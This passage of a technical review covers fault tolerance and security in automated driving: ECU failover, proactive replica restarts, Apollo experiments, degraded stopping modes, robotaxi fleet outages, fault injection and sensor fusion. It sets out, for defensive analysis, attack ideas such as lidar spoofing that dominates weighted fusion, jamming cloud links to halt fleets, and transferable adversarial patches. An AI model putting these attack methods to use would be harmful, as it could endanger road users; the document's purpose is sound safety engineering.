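1. The proxy regularly sends the ECU a random number, which the ECU must change in a fixed way and return by a deadline.
2. If the answer is late or wrong, the proxy stops forwarding that ECU's commands and requests a simplified fallback function from the other ECU.
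3. The other ECU loads the saved state from the proxy and takes control of the motor.
4. The proxy resets the failed ECU and tests it. If the fault has gone, the proxy can return control to it.

The proxy switches without first testing whether the fault is permanent, because the test might leave the motor uncontrolled for too long. A broken proxy would disable its motor, so the design uses three copies of each proxy with voting.

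To test the prototype, Dörr and colleagues cut the power to one ECU 300 times in each configuration. With a 4 ms control cycle, a challenge every millisecond and 256 bits of state, detection took at most 1.380 ms and the transfer at most 3.187 ms. The total was at most 4.567 ms, within the 50 to 100 ms that the motor example can tolerate.

The CAN bus limits how much state the proxy can pass on. In the cycle in which the transfer happens, the messages occupy

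130*k* + 285*N* + 500

bit times, where *k* is the number of challenges and *N* the number of 32-bit state variables. With four challenges and eight variables, that is 3.3 ms at 1 Mbit/s, which just fits into the 4 ms cycle. Sixteen variables would take 5.6 ms. The prototype could therefore move a motor controller this quickly, but not a perception program with gigabytes of data.

Dörr and colleagues consider only complete failures, assume that at most one ECU fails at a time, and exclude attacks. An ECU that calculates the wrong motor speed stays in control if it answers every challenge correctly. An intruder's program could keep control in the same way. It could also write false values into the saved state and then stop answering, so that the healthy ECU starts from those values. Checking the saved values against physical limits would reject the most extreme ones, but not a plausible false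 speed.

### Renewing replicas faster than an attacker can take them over

Proactive recovery restarts every replica on a schedule, because an unnoticed intrusion would not trigger a restart. Sousa, Bessani and others (2009) described how fast this has to be, and *Toward resilient autonomous driving* (Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp, 2023) applies their condition to cars.

The condition assumes that at most *f* replicas fail, by accident or through an attack, in any period of length *T*ₐ. If there are *n* replicas, *k* of them restart at a time, and each restart takes *T*ᵣ, then the system needs

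⌈*n*/*k*⌉ · *T*ᵣ < *T*ₐ.

The brackets mean rounding up, so the left side is the time needed to restart every replica once. If this is shorter than *T*ₐ, the restarts remove earlier intrusions before an attacker can control more than *f* replicas at once. For example, four replicas that restart one by one in five seconds each complete a round in 20 seconds. An attacker who needs an hour to break into a second replica will lose control of the first long before then.

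A restarting replica cannot vote, so the system needs more replicas than before. With a trusted voter, *f* + 1 healthy replicas must still produce outputs while *f* are compromised and *k* are restarting. This gives

*n* = 2*f* + *k* + 1,

or four replicas instead of three when *f* and *k* are both 1. Replicas that must agree among themselves without relying on timely messages need even more. They have to decide with only *n* − *f* − *k* answers, and any two groups of that size must still share at least *f* + 1 members. This requires

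*n* ≥ 3*f* + 2*k* + 1,

or six replicas instead of four. Restarting more of them at once shortens the round but adds to the cost. With a trusted voter and five-second restarts, six replicas that restart three at a time finish a round in 10 seconds instead of 20.

*T*ₐ is the hardest quantity to establish. If all replicas share a flaw that the attacker already has an exploit for, the attacker may need only a second to take over a majority, and no realistic restart schedule is fast enough. The same exploit also works again after a restart unless the program has changed. Lucchetti and colleagues therefore assume that the replicas differ, for example because of obfuscation, which automatically rearranges a program's code or data without changing its function. Using a new arrangement at each restart gives the attacker less time to adapt an exploit, but it does not remove flaws in the program's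 logic.

An intruder must also be unable to stop the restarts or alter the software that the replicas load, so the timer and the clean copy of the program belong in a separate, protected unit. Random faults are far easier to handle. Restarting a computer once a day will clear most accumulated memory errors, but it gives an intruder up to 24 hours before the next restart.

### Replicated control and restarted perception in Apollo

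Lucchetti and colleagues tested replication and restarts in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They connected Apollo 6.0 to SVL, a driving simulator, and ran it on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor and a powerful graphics card. The control module used only 0.07 GiB of memory, so replicating it took little extra memory. The perception module used 6.71 GiB of graphics memory, so they restarted it instead.

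In the control experiment, three copies of the module sent their commands to a voter, which compared commands whose timestamps fell within the same 5 ms window. One copy added random noise, covering the whole range of possible values, to its steering, brake and throttle commands. The car stayed on course during a two-minute drive through ten intersections with heavy traffic and pedestrians.

Voting added 2 ms of delay. Each extra copy needed 70 MiB of memory, and the voter needed 16 MiB. Late responses from a copy caused the voter to skip fewer than 0.05 per cent of votes. The voter's output differed from a healthy copy's by less than 0.1 per cent.

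These results show that voting on control commands adds little overhead, but the experiment was an easy test of security because random noise almost never matches a healthy command, so the voter can easily reject it. An intruder would be more likely to delay messages, attack the voter or try to compromise a second copy. Because the voter has fewer than 100 lines of code, Lucchetti and colleagues assume that it never fails. They also acknowledge that the operating system beneath all three copies is a single point of failure. They report no restarts of the control copies, so the experiment did not test Sousa's condition.

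Perception took 3.7 seconds to restart, varying by about 0.1 seconds, mainly because it has to load large neural networks into graphics memory. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 51 metres in that time. Lucchetti and colleagues covered this delay with Apollo's obstacle predictions, which reach eight seconds ahead. A storage module saved these predictions and supplied them in place of new perception data during the restart.

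Stored predictions can be wrong, so the design includes two checks. One looks for sudden jumps in the recorded data, which may indicate a fault or a false sensor signal. The other estimates how predictable the scene is. Predictability falls as the time since the last real measurement, the car's speed, and its speed relative to nearby obstacles increase, and it rises with the distance to those obstacles. The restart must finish before the predictions run out and before predictability drops below a set threshold.

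In quiet traffic, the car drove through the restart without disruption to its planning. In another scene, perception restarted one second before the car reached a busy junction. The storage module classified the situation as too unpredictable and withheld the stored data. The car stopped, waited for perception to return and then continued.

Lucchetti and colleagues say they did not evaluate this method thoroughly and that it currently suits only predictable situations, such as a straight lane with little traffic and good visibility. Even in those conditions, a prediction stored before perception shut down cannot include a child who runs into the road afterwards.

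The method also has a weakness against the attacks it is meant to handle. In the threat scenario, Apollo detects an attack on a sensor and shuts perception down. Restarting does not stop a roadside laser that is still pointing at the lidar. If the attacker repeats the signal after each restart, perception may never return, and the stored predictions run out after eight seconds. A false signal that changes slowly could also pass the check for sudden jumps and enter the stored data.

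Prediction is harder to restart because the planner needs the complete set of predictions each time. Lucchetti and colleagues suggest using a much simpler planner in that case to steer the car to a nearby safe place, where prediction can restart.

### Degraded driving

After many faults, a car can still do more than brake. Harder and colleagues' race car software, for example, can block a single unsafe action instead of stopping the car. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* describes a graded policy for road vehicles, with a main driving channel, a simpler safety channel with its own sensors, and four degraded modes.

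| Mode | When it starts | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | the safety channel has a fault, but the main channel works | drives normally to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort Stop | the main channel has a fault, or conditions are outside its design limits | pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe Stop | during a Comfort Stop, the main network or the main controller's monitor also fails | cuts power to the main controller, then pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
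| Emergency Stop | a further fault leaves neither channel able to steer the car to safety | brakes as hard as possible without using sensors |

The study's model of this policy has over a billion states. The study used mCRL2, a language and set of tools for model checking, to prove that the model meets five requirements. Two of these are that the system never deadlocks and that exactly one fault-free component controls the vehicle at any time.

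The check also found a mistake that testing could easily have missed. In an early version, the safety computer filled the main network with reports of a sensor fault and then failed. The main controller needed the same network to start a detour but could not send its message, so the system locked up. The tools took more than ten days to find this deadlock, which appeared only when the model's network could hold three waiting messages. The design had passed every check when the network could hold only one or two.

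The proof assumes that every fault is permanent, that the system always detects it, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. It also treats the car as safe once a Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins, so it doesn't cover the seconds when the car is still moving. An attacker can violate the assumptions about faults by staying undetected or causing a combination that the model leaves out. Flooding the main network could have much the same effect as the fault reports did in the early version. The correction lets the controller read waiting reports while it cannot send, but it would not stop an intruder from sending more.

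### Reaching a minimal risk condition

A car that brakes to a standstill may stop in a dangerous place, so stopping alone does not guarantee a minimal risk condition. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition of a successful fail-safe manoeuvre. The car must reach a minimal risk condition within a finite time, remain in it, and satisfy all safety constraints on the way. A car that reaches the hard shoulder but forces a motorcyclist off the road does not meet this definition.

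The review distinguishes reactive from proactive planning. A reactive planner chooses a fallback after the system has detected a problem, which can be too late. If a car loses its front sensors while overtaking a lorry, the lorry may block the way to the hard shoulder. A proactive planner considers such events in advance and chooses a path that leaves a way out for each. It might delay overtaking until there is a gap beyond the lorry. Zheng and colleagues find that designers mostly handle a car's internal faults reactively and increasingly use proactive planning for the behaviour of other road users.

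The equipment still working after a failure limits how well the car can stop. The review describes a "Blind Safe Stop" by Jonasson and others, which relies only on wheel-speed sensors and a steering-angle sensor after a power failure cuts off all external positioning. Without cameras or satellite positioning, small errors accumulate. If the car's direction is wrong by one degree at the start of a 160-metre stop, it will end almost 3 metres off course, enough to leave its lane.

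Zheng and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that a car detects a sensor failure immediately. A camera that slowly shifts out of alignment has no clear moment of failure, and the system may switch back and forth between normal driving and fallback. Many methods also guarantee a safe stop only if other drivers behave as the model predicts. If they don't, the manoeuvre itself may cause a collision.

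A driver who is travelling at 80 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 74 metres to stop. If a lorry ahead hides a stationary car until the driver is 50 metres from it, the driver will hit the car. Stopping can also be dangerous on a level crossing, in a tunnel with a fire or in front of an ambulance. In such places, driving on slowly with a damaged sensor may be safer.

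### Robotaxi fleets that stopped

Many robotaxis stopped in 2025 and 2026 without any reported attack. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo designed its cars to treat intersections with dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many arrived at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

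GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, for a total of at least 53 hours standing in traffic. People had to remove about 60 cars from the road by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 because of a "system malfunction", according to police cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Baidu, which operates the cars under the name Apollo Go, had hundreds in the city. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers stayed in the cars for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in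 The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause but no source for it. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. Several following cars then ran into them. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, also reports rear-end collisions and adds that the emergency call function failed in some cars.

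If the explanation is right, this could have happened without any computer in the cars failing. Each car may have followed its safety rule correctly, and the rule made a hundred cars into obstacles when one connection broke. Replicating the on-board computers would not have helped, because all the cars depended on the same outside service.

San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China suspended robotaxi permits for several months after the incident and that they were in force again by late July. Meanwhile, according to 凤凰网, a draft of a mandatory national standard would require a driving system to be able to control the car sensibly with its local computers when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

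Two other incidents in San Francisco had simpler causes. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic around the 4 July holiday. In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

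The published accounts attribute none of these stoppages to an attack. The Wuhan case is the least certain, because "system malfunction" does not identify the cause.

### Causing a stop deliberately

An attacker could imitate several of these accidents. If cars stop whenever they lose their connection, an attacker may be able to block a ring road with a radio jammer, without breaking any encryption or taking over a computer. Making many cars ask for help at the same time could overload the remote staff, as the blackout did. If cars stop for any anomaly, a false lidar echo or a flood of messages on one network could also stop them. The attacker can also choose the place and time, for example a bridge at rush hour or the exit of a fire station.

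Designers can make such attacks less damaging by matching the response to what the car has lost. A car that has lost only its cloud link can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it could finish its trip or drive to a car park. If one sensor's readings conflict with the others', the car could slow down and pull over when there is room. It would stop immediately in its lane only if it could no longer control its path. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who is quoted by Cyprus Mail, also wants operators to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

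Letting a car keep driving after an anomaly also carries a risk, because it gives an intruder more time, and the anomaly may be the only visible sign of the intrusion. A jammed cloud link, for instance, could also prevent the operator from warning the car that its software is compromised. How long a car may keep driving should therefore depend on whether independent onboard computers still confirm that its path is safe.

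Operators also need a way to halt a whole fleet, in case an intruder takes control of many cars at once. The halt command is itself an attractive target, but requiring two people with separate keys to authorise it would make misuse harder. If the cars respond by pulling over at the next safe place rather than stopping immediately, even a forged command would leave fewer of them standing in moving traffic.

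## Faulty or deceived sensors and neural networks

When a car's perception software misses a pedestrian, the usual error detectors may have nothing to detect. Every processor can be working and every message can carry a valid authentication code while the planner computes a path through where the pedestrian is standing.

### Four ways to miss a pedestrian

Four different causes can lead to the same miss:

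- **A broken sensor.** A knock has turned the camera slightly, so the software places the pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the lane.
- **A spoofed sensor.** A laser beside the road sends false echoes to the lidar, and the pedestrian seems much farther away.
- **A hardware error in the computation.** A particle flips a bit in the graphics processor, which turns a high score for "pedestrian" into a low one.
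- **A misjudged input.** Camera and processor both work, but the neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian who is carrying a large box, or one who is wearing a pattern that an attacker designed to confuse it.

Whether replication detects the miss depends on what the designer replicates.

| Cause | Same network on a second computer, same image | Second sensor of the same kind | Different kind of sensor | Different network, same image |
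|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | no | yes | yes | rarely |
| Spoofed sensor | no | only if the attack misses it | yes, unless the attack affects it too | rarely |
| Hardware error | yes | yes, with its own computer | yes, with its own computer | yes, with its own computer |
| Misjudged input | no | rarely | often | sometimes |

A second computer with the same network helps only against the hardware error. Once trained, a network is a fixed calculation. Suppose it reports a pedestrian when its score reaches 0.5, and an image with a pedestrian in it scores 0.31. A second computer that runs the same network on the same image also gets 0.31, perhaps with a difference in the seventh decimal place. The comparator detects no mismatch, and three of these computers would vote unanimously that the road is clear. In the beta-factor model, *β* for this kind of mistake is practically 1.

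### Broken sensors

A sensor that stops sending data is easy to catch because the receiving computer can detect the gap within a frame or two. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in the sensors that observe the surroundings, also lists late timestamps, lost or misordered data, and radars that fail to suppress outside interference.

The software uses timestamps to line up data from different sensors. If a cyclist approaches at 14 m/s and the camera's timestamps are off by 0.1 seconds, the camera and the lidar place the cyclist at positions 1.4 metres apart. The software may then treat one cyclist as two, or discard one of the detections. A misaligned camera causes similar errors. A misalignment of three degrees shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 30 metres away by about 1.6 metres, enough to place someone who is at the edge of the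 lane on the kerb.

Engineers can create such faults deliberately. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects physical hardware to a simulation. The test delays timestamps, falsifies a sensor's recorded position and angle, and flips bits in processor registers. If a delay exceeds what the perception software can tolerate, the test counts the frame as lost.

### Combining cameras, radar and lidar

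Cameras capture shape and colour, which helps distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in glare and darkness. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog, but gives only a coarse picture. Lidar measures distance to within centimetres, but fog, heavy rain and dirt make it less effective. Because these sensors have different weaknesses, most accidental disturbances leave at least one usable.

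In late fusion, the software first detects objects separately in each sensor's data. It then matches detections that appear to belong to the same object and combines their positions. A standard rule weights each measurement *x*ᵢ by its typical error *σ*ᵢ:

*x* = Σ(*x*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*σ*ᵢ²).

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, and an attacker makes the lidar report 40.

| Sensor | Reported distance | Typical error | Weight |
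|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 21 m | 2 m | 0.25 |
| Radar | 20 m | 0.5 m | 4 |
| Lidar (spoofed) | 40 m | 0.1 m | 100 |

Two of the three sensors are right, but the weighted average is 39.2 metres. The car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². It has to brake almost at once, but based on the fused distance, it appears to have 20 metres to spare.

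The rule gives the lidar too much weight because the weights reflect only random measurement noise. The lidar's typical error of 0.1 metres doesn't limit how far an attacker can shift its reading. Using the median of the three distances instead would give 21 metres, which is safe. The software could also check that the readings are consistent before averaging them. Here the radar and lidar differ by 20 metres, about 40 times what their noise would explain, and the camera reading is consistent with the radar's, so the software should reject the lidar reading. The minibus that Li and colleagues tested similarly outvoted its lidar when a laser created a false obstacle.

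If the attacker also makes the camera report 40 metres, the median becomes 40 and the consistency check rejects the radar, the only correct sensor. A majority vote among three kinds of sensor can tolerate one deceived kind, just as triple modular redundancy tolerates one faulty computer.

A single attack can sometimes mislead two kinds of sensor. For example, an object with a carefully chosen shape can deceive both camera and lidar, since both record its shape. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) cites earlier work on physical attacks that aim to cause collisions despite fused sensors. It also cites an attack that distorts lidar data without a laser. Each lidar sweep takes time, so the software corrects the measured points for the car's movement. If an attacker falsifies the car's estimated trajectory, this correction puts the points in the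 wrong places. In such a car, a vote between lidar and satellite positioning would give less protection than it appears to, because the lidar data may depend on the positioning.

Accidental faults can also affect several sensors at once. Fog degrades both camera and lidar data, and a fault in a shared clock makes every timestamp wrong. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a tool that injects faults into a driving system that fuses sensor data and searches for cases where the car drives unsafely. FADE covers failed sensor components and environmental causes, but not spoofing.

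The designer must also decide how many sensors have to detect an object before the car reacts. Suppose each of three sensors independently misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. If two must agree, the car misses about 0.7 per cent. If one is enough, it misses about 0.01 per cent, but an attacker who spoofs a single sensor can then stop the car with an obstacle that does not exist. Requiring two detections prevents this, but the car then ignores a pedestrian in dark clothes whom only the lidar detects. A compromise is to slow down when one sensor reports an object and brake hard only when a second confirms it, if there is still time.

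### Why most bit flips do no harm

ASU News' *A soft approach to a hard problem in autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports that about 90 per cent of hardware faults in the computation cause no problem, for example because the program never reads the corrupted value again. Others make the program crash or hang, which a watchdog can detect. The rest cause silent data corruption, where the program continues with a wrong result.

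The effect of a bit flip in a neural network depends heavily on which bit flips and how long the error lasts. For example, a weight of 0.5 may be stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Of the 32 bits, 23 belong to the fraction, and flipping any one of them changes the weight to at most 0.75. The network multiplies weights by inputs and adds up thousands of the products, so one slightly wrong weight rarely changes the result. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh every other number in the sum. An error in an intermediate result affects one frame, but an error in a stored weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the weight.

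The rest of the driving software masks many errors that get through. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. The software computes new results many times a second, so a wrong one is soon replaced. Sensor fusion and command smoothing dampen sudden changes. The car also usually has enough room to correct a small mistake.

Researchers injected 2,400 random bit flips into a graphics processor running Nvidia's driving software for a simulated car. Only 1.9 per cent changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and none of these made the car unsafe. Another 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang. Some errors lasted longer than one frame, and in the worst case the software misclassified an object for eight frames in a row, or about a second.

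### Searching for the few dangerous faults

Random injection is therefore a slow way to find dangerous faults. In 2019, Jha and colleagues built a tool called DriveFI that predicts which faults are worth simulating. For every moment of a drive, it compares two distances: *d*_safe, how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*_stop, how far it needs to stop. The difference is the safety potential,

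*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop.

A fault is critical if *δ* is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. The search works as follows:

1. DriveFI simulates a drive without faults and records the variables, such as speed, obstacle positions and throttle.
2. For each recorded moment and each possible fault, it sets one variable to a false value.
3. A Bayesian network predicts the car's movement in the next time step. This is a statistical model in which each variable depends on the ones that feed into it. Its links follow the flow of data in the driving software, and it learns their strengths from simulated drives with and without faults.
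4. DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance and lists the fault if *δ* is no longer positive.
5. The simulator runs the listed faults in full to check the prediction.

In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s on a highway when another car changes lanes in front of it, which cuts the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. If a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

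Jha and colleagues considered 41 types of fault at 2,400 moments, or 98,400 faults per drive. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. DriveFI searched three drives with Baidu's Apollo software in less than four hours and listed 561 critical faults. Simulating these took about another 54 hours, and 460 of them caused hazards, nearly all collisions with a pedestrian. By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards.

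This comparison overstates the advantage somewhat. The claimed speed-up of 3,690 times is based only on the four hours of searching, and including the 54 hours of simulation reduces it to a few hundred. The random injections also differed from the faults that DriveFI searched. About one in 530 of those faults was critical, so 5,000 random picks from the same set should have included around nine critical faults. But nearly half of the random injections were the bit flips in Nvidia's software, which are a milder test. The results are also for software from 2019, and newer versions may have different weak points.

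The list of critical faults also showed where the software was vulnerable. Of the faults DriveFI selected, 24 per cent were in the throttle command and 15 per cent were in the object class after sensor fusion. None were in the object class from the camera alone, because the other sensors could correct it. Fusion can therefore correct errors in its inputs, but an error in its output reaches the planner directly.

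Only 68 of the 7,200 moments were critical. A random fault is unlikely to coincide with one of them, but an intruder in the driving software can wait for a critical moment before acting.

### Protecting some stages more than others

Wan and colleagues propose duplicating hardware only for the late stages, which are short and sensitive to errors, and using lower-overhead software checks for perception and localisation. They call this approach Vulnerability-Adaptive Protection.

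The software check detects outliers. If an object's position suddenly jumps between two frames, the check repeats the calculation or replaces the result with a recent average. Planning and control run on two processor cores, which compare their results. If the results differ, the program repeats the step from saved messages, which is much faster than restoring a checkpoint of the whole memory.

To compare the method with uniform protection, Wan and colleagues injected bit flips into Autoware, an open-source driving program.

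| Protection | Delay from sensing to action | Extra computing energy | Share of errors that affect the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | none | 46.5% |
| Outlier checks on every stage | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
| Running every stage twice | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three complete computers | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
| Two computers with full checkpoints | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| Vulnerability-Adaptive Protection | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

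The extra 9 ms come entirely from the outlier checks on perception and localisation. At the test vehicle's speed of 5.6 m/s, this delay adds only 5 centimetres to the shortest distance at which the vehicle can still avoid an object. Checking planning for outliers would have added far more delay, because a planner's output often changes abruptly for good reason. Each false alarm triggers a repeat, which raised the planning time from 35 to 106 ms.

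Wan and colleagues conclude that this level of protection can satisfy ASIL D. That conclusion is too strong, because the standard also covers permanent and latent faults, and they tested only bit flips lasting a single clock cycle. They also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory and caches.

An intruder who shifts an object's position by a few centimetres per frame would stay below the threshold for outliers. A child who steps out from behind a van could be wrongly flagged as an outlier, and an average of earlier frames would not include the child. Wan and colleagues report that such false alarms are rare in perception, but one in this situation could be fatal.

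### Giving alternate frames to two copies

Another way to save computing power is to use the similarity between consecutive images. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, by Jha, Cui and colleagues, presents DiverseAV, a method that runs two copies of the driving software on one computer. One copy receives the odd-numbered frames and the other receives the even-numbered frames. Each does about half the work, so the method needs twice the memory but no second processor.

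Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so healthy copies should issue similar steering, throttle and brake commands. The method learns from normal driving how much the commands usually differ, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. A transient fault normally affects only one copy. A permanent fault affects both, but often in different ways, because the bits that encode the scene change from frame to frame. In real driving recordings, the median pixel differed in 8 of its 24 bits between consecutive frames, while the centre of a typical object moved by only 5 pixels.

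Jha and colleagues tested DiverseAV in three simulated emergencies, such as a car cutting in. In 3,039 runs with a fault in the graphics processor, 19 ended in an accident and another 18 took the car more than 2 metres off its normal course. DiverseAV detected about 87 per cent of the dangerous faults, typically well over a second in advance, and about 87 per cent of its alarms were for dangerous faults. Checking a single copy's commands for outliers detected only 52 per cent of these faults, which accounted for only 17 per cent of its alarms. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that outlier checks work poorly in the late stages.

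Thirteen per cent of the dangerous faults went undetected, but most faults were harmless, so only one or two in a thousand were both dangerous and undetected. However, whether a fault is harmless depends on the traffic, and the three scenarios cover few traffic conditions. The 150 runs without faults produced no false alarms, but they add up to at most two and a half hours of driving, so a car that stopped needlessly once a day could easily have produced none either.

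DiverseAV does not cover sensor faults or misjudged inputs. An adversarial pattern worn by a pedestrian appears in every frame, so both copies will probably make the same mistake. The method may catch an attack that disturbs only a single frame, because only one copy receives that frame.

### Injecting the wrong picture directly

A planner receives the same wrong list of objects whether the cause is a broken lidar, a laser attack or a neural network error. Nascimento and colleagues therefore alter the list directly, without reproducing the cause. They call these false perceptions hallucinations.

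In the simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights. Five other cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the car must find a gap. The experiment compared 8,695 runs without injected hallucinations with 9,661 runs with injection switched on. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with injection. The figures imply that the share of runs ending in a collision rose from about 1.3 to 3.9 per cent.

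| Hallucination | What the planner receives | Odds of a collision relative to no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | one real car is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | every car in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees is missing | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | positions are turned by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom perception | there is an extra car | 2.23 |
| Latency | information is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
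| Linear drift | distances are wrong by up to 100 per cent | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The results depended heavily on details of the scene. A drift of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but drifts to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. This is a reason to be careful with slow protection methods, since full checkpoints added about 0.45 seconds in Wan and colleagues' tests, which is between those two delays.

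Some runs counted as hallucination runs contained no hallucination. For permanent hallucinations, one random draw per run determined whether a hallucination was injected, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent, so on average only about 18 per cent of those runs contained one. An active hallucination is therefore much more dangerous than it appears from the table.

The same point casts doubt on a second result. Nascimento and colleagues report that permanent hallucinations reduced the average minimum distance to other cars by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. If only 18 per cent of the runs were affected, the average in those runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original 8.62 metres, so something else probably differed between the two groups of runs. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each fault was active.

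The planner in this test was deliberately simple and had no independent monitor, so the results indicate which errors an unprotected planner handles worst at this crossing. Losing a real car was about twice as bad as seeing a false one, which supports fusion rules that keep an object when only one sensor reports it. An attacker who could do either would presumably choose to hide a real car.

### Whether an attack on one network works on another

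Using two different networks is the obvious remedy when one might misjudge an input. How much this helps against an attacker depends on whether an image that fools one network also fools the other.

The usual test is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the person or object carrying it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on a detector available for study and then uses it against a different detector in the car, which requires no access to the car's software.

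Recent studies seem to disagree about how well adversarial patches transfer between detectors. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, observes that attackers usually design a patch for one detector and that such patches transfer poorly to others. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Patches also transferred in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which has a different structure.

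The difference is mostly in the attacker's effort. Xue trains each patch against several detectors at once to exploit weaknesses they share, and reports better transfer than earlier attacks in both digital and real-world tests. Both studies present a new attack, which gives them some reason to describe earlier ones as weak, but both report that an attacker who aims for transfer can achieve a good deal of it.

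How well a patch works also depends on the pictures used to train it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that attackers usually train patches for transfer attacks on low-resolution pictures, such as the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs, and that these patches tend to perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. The pedestrian study also used INRIA, along with a more varied collection, so its strong results may not carry over fully to a car's cameras. This weakness is unlikely to protect cars for long, because attackers can train on high-resolution pictures too.

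A designer needs to know how often both networks miss the same pedestrian. Suppose a patch fools network A in 80 per cent of cases, and the car brakes if either network detects someone. If the patch fools network B in only 10 per cent of cases, both fail together in at most 10 per cent. If it fools B in 70 per cent, both fail together in at least 50 per cent and possibly in 70. A second network therefore protects much better against a patch made for one detector than against a patch made for many. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in accidental faults, with independently written programs sharing more mistakes than chance would explain.

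If the car brakes when either network detects someone, it also brakes for false alarms from either one. As with diverse programs, this makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car.

Diversity probably helps more when the second system works on a different principle. Nvidia's software, for example, had a separate network that looked for free road surface instead of objects. In Jha and colleagues' tests, this made the car less sensitive to the deletion of an obstacle from the object list. But both networks may still depend on the same camera. The lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex uses neither a camera nor a neural network, so a flat printed pattern should have little effect on it. An attacker would have to deceive the lidar as well.

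## Evidence of safety against random faults and against attackers

Even a car with replicated computers, an independent monitor and three kinds of sensor will sometimes fail, so somebody has to judge whether it will fail rarely enough to carry passengers. Engineers can use the failure rates of the parts to calculate how often random faults will cause a failure, but they have no such rates for attacks.

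### Fault trees

Engineers build a fault tree by starting with a serious failure and working back to its possible causes. For example, a car might lose steering if at least two of its three steering computers fail, or if their shared power supply fails. An OR gate joins two causes when either is enough, and engineers add their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. An AND gate joins two causes that must both occur, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent.

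From the tree, engineers derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the loss. This example has four: the supply alone, and each of the three pairs of computers. If the supply fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in an hour and each computer with probability 10⁻⁵, the total is

10⁻⁷ + 3 × (10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.003 × 10⁻⁷.

The supply accounts for 99.7 per cent of this, so a fourth computer would achieve almost nothing and a second supply a great deal.

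Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, suggest setting reliability targets for components according to the size of the cut sets they belong to, but add that size alone can mislead. Two sensors that each fail with probability 1 per cent form a cut set whose failure probability is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times that of the single power supply.

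### Markov models

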